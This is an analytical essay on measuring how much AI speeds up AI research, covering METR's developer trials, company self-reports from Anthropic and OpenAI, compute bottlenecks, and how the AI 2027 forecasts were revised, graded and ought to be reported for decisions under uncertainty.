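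The 30% can't be assumed to hold for AI companies, whose research code is mostly internal software. Releases are also a poor counterpart to research results, since a research team might test ten ideas instead of three and find a better training method without publishing anything extra. The warning about measuring early stages of the work still applies, however. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

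### Trials without enough volunteers

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when developers choose for themselves whether to use AI. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three such trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each trial gave an AI autocomplete tool to randomly selected developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so even trials with thousands of participants can give imprecise estimates.

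METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025, with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Critics of fast timelines have often cited this result, but it reflects the tools of early 2025.

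In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the trial couldn't provide a reliable estimate. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might be told to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take him twenty.

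If a developer withholds the few tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the gain. Suppose a developer has 90 tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it, and ten tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI saves about 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds those ten tasks, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this selection worse. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while several agents ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound and believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

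A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect. It still estimates a speed-up of only about 20%. But any such adjustment has to infer what the missing tasks were like from those that developers did submit. If developers withheld tasks that AI would cut from twenty hours to two, and the data include hardly any like them, the adjustment will miss them.

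As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial works worst when AI's effect is large. Surveys don't have that problem, but they require people to estimate how they would have worked without AI, and METR's first trial showed that people can get this badly wrong. In METR's May survey, respondents estimated that the value of their work with AI was 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR suspects is because they were thinking of its earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual gains.

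The survey also provides a loose check on Kokotajlo's simple uplift model from August 2026. The model implies a coding uplift of 3.6 by March 2027, well above the respondents' forecast. The check is loose because the respondents forecast the value of all work, not just coding uplift, but they clearly expected slower growth than his model implies.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Public trials study ordinary programmers, while the forecasts depend on a few thousand people at AI companies who use newer models and have much larger computing budgets. Most of what outsiders know about these people comes from the companies.

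In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Counting only those projects leaves out some of the extra work people did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about self-reports. With a labour exponent of 0.25, four times as much labour would make software progress 1.4 times as fast.

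Anthropic also repeats one engineering test with each new model, in which the AI has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Because the task stays the same, the test is good evidence that AI has improved at optimising code, but not that research has sped up by a similar amount. If this kind of optimisation took 5% of researchers' time, doing it instantly would save them only that 5%.

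Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring research taste, the skill that matters most in the AI Futures Model once coding is automated. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the two choices. The company's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test shows improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general.

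In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work.

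These percentages don't determine f in Amdahl's law. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and it gave no help elsewhere, labour would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as productive. If supervising those tasks took a quarter of the time people used to spend on them, the multiplier would be 1.24. If people no longer spent any time on the 90%, it would be 10. The index gives little indication of where Anthropic falls in that range, because it records who does the work rather than how long people still spend on it. Claude also does the rating, using internal documents and Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

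OpenAI measured activity in its research organisation. By mid-August 2026, the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. But an hour of agent time can replace a day of human work or produce nothing, so the ratio doesn't measure how much labour the agents contributed. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. That is closer to research output, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

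OpenAI's success rates are less impressive. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes still needed a human to intervene at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Naam uses the same reports to argue that progress on OpenAI's real tasks has been slow.

In an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. Agents had done much better in an earlier Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between a weak baseline and the best achievable score, while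 two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written a scoring rule the agents could work towards, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents may therefore speed up research a lot when results can be scored automatically, but much less when people have to judge their quality.

### Starting from the progress

From the evidence above, researchers can use AI's effect on tasks to estimate its effect on overall progress. They can also measure how fast AI improves, then estimate how much of any acceleration came from AI's help. This second method avoids the uncertain steps between tasks and progress, and the measured rate already reflects review, failed experiments and every other bottleneck.

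In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of a twofold acceleration. If that share applies on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures forecasters used. A share of 50% would give 1.41, and 20% would give 1.15. The measured acceleration is the same in all three cases, so the multiplier depends on the guess about AI's share.

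Extra chips, extra staff or the new training method that nostalgebraist pointed to could also explain an acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's later estimate doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a recent doubling isn't yet a sustained one. But that means the case for a large multiplier rests on a short period.

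The delay between research and a model's release makes it harder to tell how much AI tools contributed to progress. Researchers who work faster this month may improve a model that comes out half a year later, after computing power has increased further. Faster growth in published scores could therefore come from an earlier generation of AI tools or from newer chips.

### How strong is the loop?

A large multiplier today would not show whether progress can keep accelerating. That depends on whether better software increases research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. To judge this, forecasters also need to know the returns to research and how much a shortage of chips limits those returns.

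Researchers estimate returns by comparing past growth in research inputs with past growth in software efficiency. Suppose a field's staff doubles every year and its software efficiency triples, which is about 1.6 doublings. The returns appear to be 1.6, above the threshold of 1 for a software explosion. But suppose its computing power for experiments also grew fourfold each year, and computing power matters as much as staff. The combined input then doubled one and a half times a year, and the returns to it are about 1.06. If the number of chips is fixed and only labour grows, the returns are half that, or 0.53. Whether past growth implies that a software explosion is possible therefore depends on how much of the improvement came from bigger experiments.

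This uncertainty is one reason Davidson and Houlden's range for the returns, 0.4 to 3.6, is so wide. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated returns for several kinds of software, including a little below 1 for Stockfish, a chess program with an unusually complete development record. Chess programs differ from language models in many ways, and nobody has comparably complete records for a leading AI company.

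In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu try to estimate directly how well labour can replace computing power, using data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought more of it per researcher. If this shift was large, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

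Estimates of whether AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips depend on how computing power is measured. When Whitfill and Wu used total research computing power, they found that labour and computing power were good substitutes, which suggests that AI researchers could. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models of the day. Those models had grown along with the companies' computing power, so the number of such experiments per researcher had risen far less. By this measure, labour and computing power were complements, with an elasticity of substitution close to zero, and extra AI researchers would soon run out of experiments to run.

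The better measure depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, total computing power is the better measure. If it often fails on large models, the number of large experiments matters more. Four companies over a decade provide too little data to settle this statistically, but a company's own records of which small-scale results held at full scale might be enough.

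At the midpoints of Kwa's parameter ranges, when AI can do half of the tasks, doubling software efficiency lets AI take over enough extra work to raise research effort by about 2.6%, but it also makes further improvements require 57% more research effort. Even with the most favourable value of every parameter, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself while people still do some of the work. This is partly because Kwa makes conservative assumptions and leaves out a separate role for research taste.

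Cunningham and colleagues similarly found in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. The progress multiplier could still be well above 1, because even a weak loop brings the milestone forward. The finding is evidence against an explosion already being under way, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after AI can do nearly all the research, because people's remaining share of the work then stops slowing research down.

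### What better data could settle

Researchers can measure some of these quantities with ordinary methods and others only with the companies' help. A few won't be observable until AI already does most of the research.

| Quantity | When researchers can measure it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on given tasks | Now | Trials with fixed tasks |
| Share of research work AI can do (f) | Now, roughly | Work logs, surveys, trials |
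| How fast that share grows (v) | With repeated access to companies | The same tasks, rated with older and newer models |
| Value of extra labour and extra chips | With experiments inside companies | Different budgets for comparable teams |
| Growing difficulty of improvements (b) | Partly, with companies' records | Research inputs compared with efficiency gains |
| Present progress multiplier | With access, but the attribution needs judgement | Rates of progress, adjusted for staff, chips and new methods |
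| Multiplier near full automation | Only once AI does most of the research | Direct observation |

To measure task speed, METR is considering a return to fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most. It is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments and randomising people instead of tasks. Randomising people would also solve the task-selection problem, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. These designs would show whether people's own estimates of the speedup are roughly correct, but none would measure research output.

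To estimate f, researchers need to know what share of the work each kind of task makes up. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a common list of research tasks, modelled on the American government's database of occupations. Surveys could ask about uplift on each task, and companies could sort their AI usage into the same categories. OpenAI has already categorized its own usage with the list, so other companies could publish comparable figures. These figures would be more useful if they included the human hours spent on each task, since the volume of AI-written code doesn't measure the time people still spend checking it.

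The growth of f affects the date more than its present value does, but growth is much harder to measure precisely. Suppose surveys find that AI could do 25% of the tasks at the start of a year and 50% at the end, while effective compute grew thirteenfold. If both trends continue along Kwa's S-shaped curve, AI will reach 99% about four years later. But with a moderate error in the first survey, such as a true figure of 35%, the same calculation gives more than seven years. Repeating the survey every few months would reduce the error, as would asking people to redo the same work with last year's model.

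Measuring the value of chips and labour requires a different kind of experiment, which only AI companies can run. A company could give comparable teams different amounts of computing power, or different access to its best model, and compare what they discover in six months. The results would be noisy, because there are few teams and discoveries are irregular, and a company in a race has little reason to hold some of its researchers back. But the exponent on labour determines whether a fourfold gain in labour becomes a multiplier of 1.15 or 2, and employee surveys can't measure it. Kwa found that this exponent has only a modest effect on his date for 99% automation, because the supply of chips grows so quickly in his model. The exponent matters much more to forecasters who expect AI to keep accelerating when the supply of chips is limited.

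Partial evidence can count against a model before the milestone arrives. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for publishing simulations, which predict quantities such as coding uplift along the way. Its November revision came from comparing such predictions with observations. But a model could predict the multiplier correctly at 1.7 and be badly wrong at 10, because review, experiments or research taste might become the main constraint only between those two values.

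*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also notes that the data depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Outsiders can already check whether AI makes programmers faster, but only a company can show whether the extra speed has led to better AI than its chips and staff would have produced without it.

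## How should a forecast that contains guesses be reported and used?

People who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about how to use a forecast that rests partly on guesses. titotal had seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027*, and he wants a model to have strong conceptual support or tests against data before anyone acts on it. He accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise but declined to offer his own, because he expected precise yearly forecasts to make people overconfident and unprepared for stranger outcomes. He instead recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warned against actions that could go very badly if the forecast is wrong.

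The AI Futures Project argued that even an imperfect model is better than intuition alone, and compared its scenario to military war games about Taiwan. Planners can't predict how such a war would go, but trying to predict it leaves them better prepared.

### Can people avoid relying on a forecast?

Lifland's law student ignores advanced AI and so assumes that it is far away. The AI Futures Project's reply describes another person, who avoids costly commitments because the future is so uncertain. That person is acting as if advanced AI could be close. Neither has named a probability, but each choice makes sense only if the probability that advanced AI is close falls within some range.

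These cases show that decisions depend on timelines, but not that a model improves those decisions, since a misleading model can be worse than a sensible hunch. The AI Futures Project's best guess in December 2025 was that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Such a record would mainly support simple extrapolations like METR's, and only weakly support a model that adds accelerations nobody has measured.

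In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi sided with the forecasters on this question. He argued that titotal was holding the model to the standards of physics, which no forecast of human affairs can meet, and that people can't postpone their decisions until a better model exists. He agreed with another commenter that a model has to reach some minimum quality, not just be the least bad one available. He thought this one did, although he wanted more uncertainty in nearly all its inputs.

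No model of research feedback can fully meet titotal's standard until AI does much of the research, which is too late for anyone who wants to prepare. This is a reason to act on weaker evidence while still acknowledging that it is weak.

A forecaster who uses both a model and intuition also has to decide which to follow when they conflict. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wrote that the new model's dates seemed too late to him, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. By August 2026 his median was two years earlier, so his intuition had been closer to his later view than the model was. One case doesn't show that intuition is generally better, and nobody yet knows which date is right.

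titotal is not free of forecasts either. He wrote that he was confident a "software-only singularity" would not work, meaning that AI could not keep improving itself explosively without more chips. Zvi noted that the critique gives no reasons for this. It is a strong belief about research feedback, and anyone who shared it would make different plans from someone who thought such an explosion had an even chance of happening.

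### One decision, two forecasts

Suppose a student has a place at law school. If AI leaves legal careers much as they are, the degree makes her $100,000 better off over her lifetime, after all costs. If AI makes the degree worthless soon after she graduates, she loses $300,000 in fees and missed earnings. The chance of that loss is 10% in a forecast without accelerations and 30% in a forecast with them. These numbers are illustrative.

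Her expected gain from going is

0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $300,000 = $60,000

under the forecast without accelerations, and

0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $300,000 = −$20,000

under the forecast with them. She should go in one case and not in the other. The two outcomes balance when the chance is 25%.

More generally, if p is the chance that AI makes the degree worthless, getting the degree is better when the possible loss is less than (1 − p)/p times the possible gain. That multiple is 9 when p is 10% and about 2.3 when p is 30%.

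| Possible loss compared with possible gain | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Go | Go |
| 3 times as large | Go | Don't go |
| 10 times as large | Don't go | Don't go |

The dispute over accelerations affects her choice only if the loss is between 2.3 and 9 times the gain.

One way to follow titotal's advice is to look for options outside that range. A scholarship of $150,000 would halve her possible loss and raise her possible gain to $250,000. The loss would then be smaller than the gain, so going would be the better choice under both forecasts. She would have a robust plan without needing a better forecast.

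A timelines model estimates when AI will replace programmers at an AI company, so it doesn't give her the 10% or the 30% directly. She also has to guess how soon after that clients would stop paying lawyers, and that guess may matter more to her than the growth of time horizons.

### Does robustness need probabilities?

Some rules for making robust decisions use no probabilities. One is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the student goes to law school and AI makes her degree worthless, she is $300,000 worse off than if she had not gone. If she doesn't go and AI changes little, she misses out on $100,000. Under this rule she should not go, because $100,000 is the smaller regret.

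This standard gives the same answer even if the chance of losing her investment is one in a thousand, so few people who followed it would ever train for a long career. She could leave very unlikely outcomes off her list, but she would need probabilities to decide which ones those are.

Lifland made a similar point about the phrase "extreme uncertainty", which can support opposite plans depending on how it is read. It could mean that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, which puts the chance that it arrives during a three-year degree at 0.3%. It could also mean giving at least some weight to people at AI companies, many of whom expect it within a few years. The AI Futures Project agrees with titotal that people should look for robust plans, but thinks such plans have to work if AI arrives soon.

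Checking whether a decision is robust therefore requires probabilities, but rough ones are often enough. The student only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 25%. Corrections to the 2025 model lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. If she had used those figures as her own estimate, the correction wouldn't have changed her decision, because both are above 25%.

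One reader who admired titotal's critique still thought it was aimed at the wrong people, since far more people ignore AI than overreact to it. He argued that common responses to short timelines, such as saving less for a few years or delaying having children, are reasonable hedges that do no permanent harm if AI arrives late. But both can do permanent harm. Some people who postpone having children will no longer be able to have them, and saving less for a few years reduces a pension by more than the amount not saved. Doing nothing is also risky, but people still have to compare those risks with the risks of hedging.

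The same reader, who works on AI governance, doubted that robust plans always exist in his field. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might seek influence with the present government, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise. Someone who splits their time between the two may be of little use in either case. A field can hedge more easily than one person because different people can prepare for different dates. The forecast helps decide how many people should prepare for each, so a modest change in probability moves a few people rather than reversing the plan.

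### One distribution or several?

The 2025 model mixed its growth cases into one distribution, with a weight of 45% on accelerating horizon growth in Lifland's version. If the student gives that weight to her 30% forecast and the rest to her 10% forecast, the combined chance is

0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 10% = 19%.

The combined forecast of 19% is below 25%, so she should go. But she can't tell from that figure alone how much her decision depends on the disputed acceleration. If she also has the two separate forecasts, she can work out that she would need to be more than 75% sure of the acceleration to change her mind. She can also replace the forecasters' weight with her own.

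Separate results can also show that a disagreement matters less than it seems. In a reply that Zvi quotes, Lifland said that someone who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that horizon growth doesn't accelerate by itself should still give a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Rejecting that acceleration is therefore not enough to dismiss the date.

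Forecasters can't report a result for every combination of dynamics, however, because two dynamics that are either in or out give four results, and five give 32. A list of results without weights doesn't show how likely the forecasters think each one is, and readers may pick the date they like best. The most useful report gives a combined forecast with its weights, then repeats the forecast leaving out, one at a time, the one or two dynamics that change it most.

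Forecasters can go further by letting readers change a model's values. The AI Futures Project does this on its website for its December 2025 model, in which many of the values are guesses. Two people who disagree can then find out which input is responsible. But visitors can also change one value without changing others that should change with it, as happened when different people set horizon growth to exponential and got dates 15 years apart. Forecasters could reduce this problem by also offering a few complete sets of values, each representing one coherent view.

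The group also reports an overall judgement separately from the model's output. With Lifland's settings, the December model's median for an automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data, which the model doesn't include. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes than he had for the previous model because the forecasters had tested the new one better.

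Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution at both ends. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that human-level AI still wouldn't exist in 2050. This adjustment fits his stated view that the model could be wrong in either direction.

An adjustment of a year and a half is about as large as the effect of some of the disputed dynamics, so readers should be able to see it. They also need both dates to avoid counting the same concern twice. Someone who expects a shortage of training data can add their own delay to the late 2030 date, since the mid-2032 date already includes a delay.

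### The graph that the model did not produce

Numbers and graphs can make a forecast look better supported than it is. titotal worried that casual readers of *AI 2027* would see its data, five research appendices and simulation code, and assume the dates came from rigorous extrapolation. The AI Futures Project pointed out that its front page called the scenario a "best guess" and described predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task. The timelines forecast itself had no such explicit warning until the group added its disclaimer about intuitive judgement.

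The most prominent number, the 2027 in the scenario's title, was also somewhat earlier than the forecasters' medians. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website explaining this and saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year. Almost a million people had visited the site within weeks of its release, long before the note appeared.

A graph on the site caused more confusion. It accompanied an explanation of why the forecasters expected a superhuman coder in early 2027, and it showed a steep curve running through METR's past measurements and into the future. Readers could reasonably assume that the timelines model had produced the curve, but titotal noticed that the curve's doubling times didn't match the model's. The horizon took about a year and a half to grow from 8 seconds to 16, but only a year to grow from 16 to 30. The doubling time therefore fell by about a third,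 far more than the model or the graph's caption implied.

Lifland confirmed that the curve wasn't output from the model. He had drawn a simplified version to show roughly how fast AI improves in the scenario. He had planned to replace it with a real run of the simulation but ran out of time before publication. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. The group found the coding error in the curve only much later.

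By then the forecasters had compared new results with the curve. Scott Alexander, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, said new results from OpenAI's models fell on the faster curve "we predicted". Kokotajlo said the data seemed consistent with the scenario's superexponential prediction, but that it was far too early to tell.

The AI Futures Project apologised for the coding error and for not using a real run of the model, and published a revised graph with the original curve beside simulated ones. But it thought titotal had exaggerated the problem, because the caption described how the curve was made without stating that the model had produced it. The group also argued that the mistake had made its case look weaker, because the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical runs and the new results would have looked even better against those runs.

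That was true of those results, but the same curve also made GPT-5's result in August 2025 look like strong evidence against the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that METR's 80% horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the drawn curve. Readers would therefore judge the forecast a success or a failure depending on which curve they had seen.

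Forecasters can prevent this by plotting the model's actual output and stating whose inputs produced it. If they draw an illustration instead, they should label it as one on the image itself, because people share graphs without the text around them.

The economist Tyler Cowen took titotal's findings as proof that forecasts like this need traditional peer review. Zvi replied that titotal's critique was the peer review, and that publishing a model and then correcting it was how the process should work. One of his readers objected that reviewers normally check a paper before publication, whereas most of *AI 2027*'s eventual readers saw it before anyone had checked it thoroughly. Public review found the errors, but corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the original. If a forecast is likely to spread widely, at least one outsider should run its code before publication.

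### Grading predictions before the date arrives

A forecast for 2030 is hard to check in 2026, but *AI 2027* also made many predictions for 2025. For each one they could measure, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. A score of 1 means the same pace, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is an example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue reached about $20 billion a year, more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the forecasters had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it rose only to 74.5%.

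The forecasters' overall figure of roughly 65% of the scenario's pace depended on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. A simple mean of all 15 gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of how capable AI had become.

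The grade can also be converted into dates. In the scenario, the rapid advance to superintelligence starts 21 months after April 2025 and ends after 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the forecasters moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This conversion assumes that one delay applies to the whole scenario, including the parts that had hardly begun in 2025. But the grade mostly measures ordinary progress in computing power, revenue and test scores. It provides little evidence about research feedback, which has most of its effect later in the scenario. Research feedback and ordinary progress can diverge, as they did by November 2026, when the forecasters estimated that AI's speed-up at Anthropic was ahead of the scenario and the other quantities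 were behind it.

The forecasters did grade AI's effect on research speed, but against their own estimates. They had lowered their estimate for early 2025 after METR's first trial, which was published after the scenario. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI makes research 10% faster and expects this to reach 20% within a year. Later evidence persuades them that the true figures were 5% at the start and 10% a year later. AI's contribution has doubled as predicted, but it has only reached the original estimate of the starting level, so a comparison with the original numbers shows no growth. A grade on a quantity like this combines errors about the starting level with errors about growth.

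A missed prediction may not be evidence against a model's disputed feature. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of forecasts for that year. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Forecasters who had not used the *AI 2027* model also overestimated the benchmark score, so that miss isn't good evidence against the model's accelerations.

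A good average score can also hide a serious error in the input that matters most. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would transform the economy by estimating how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. Her median was 2050. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, found that she had come close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she had assumed that algorithmic progress, the most important input, would be 30% a year, and Alexander put the real figure at 200%.

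Intermediate predictions are most useful when rival models give different ones. For a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*, a typical run of the 2025 model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, while the replacement model gives about a year. These predictions differ by a factor of roughly 17 even though both models are tuned to the same scenario, so a reliable measurement of horizons that long, if METR can make one, could show which model describes the path better.

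It also helps if forecasters say beforehand how they will respond to a result. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AI sooner if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew less. He set no such threshold for AI's effect on coding speed, but promised to re-estimate the model's values once a reliable trend was available. A threshold for coding speed would have been more useful for judging research feedback than the one for revenue, because companies can earn far more without doing research any faster.
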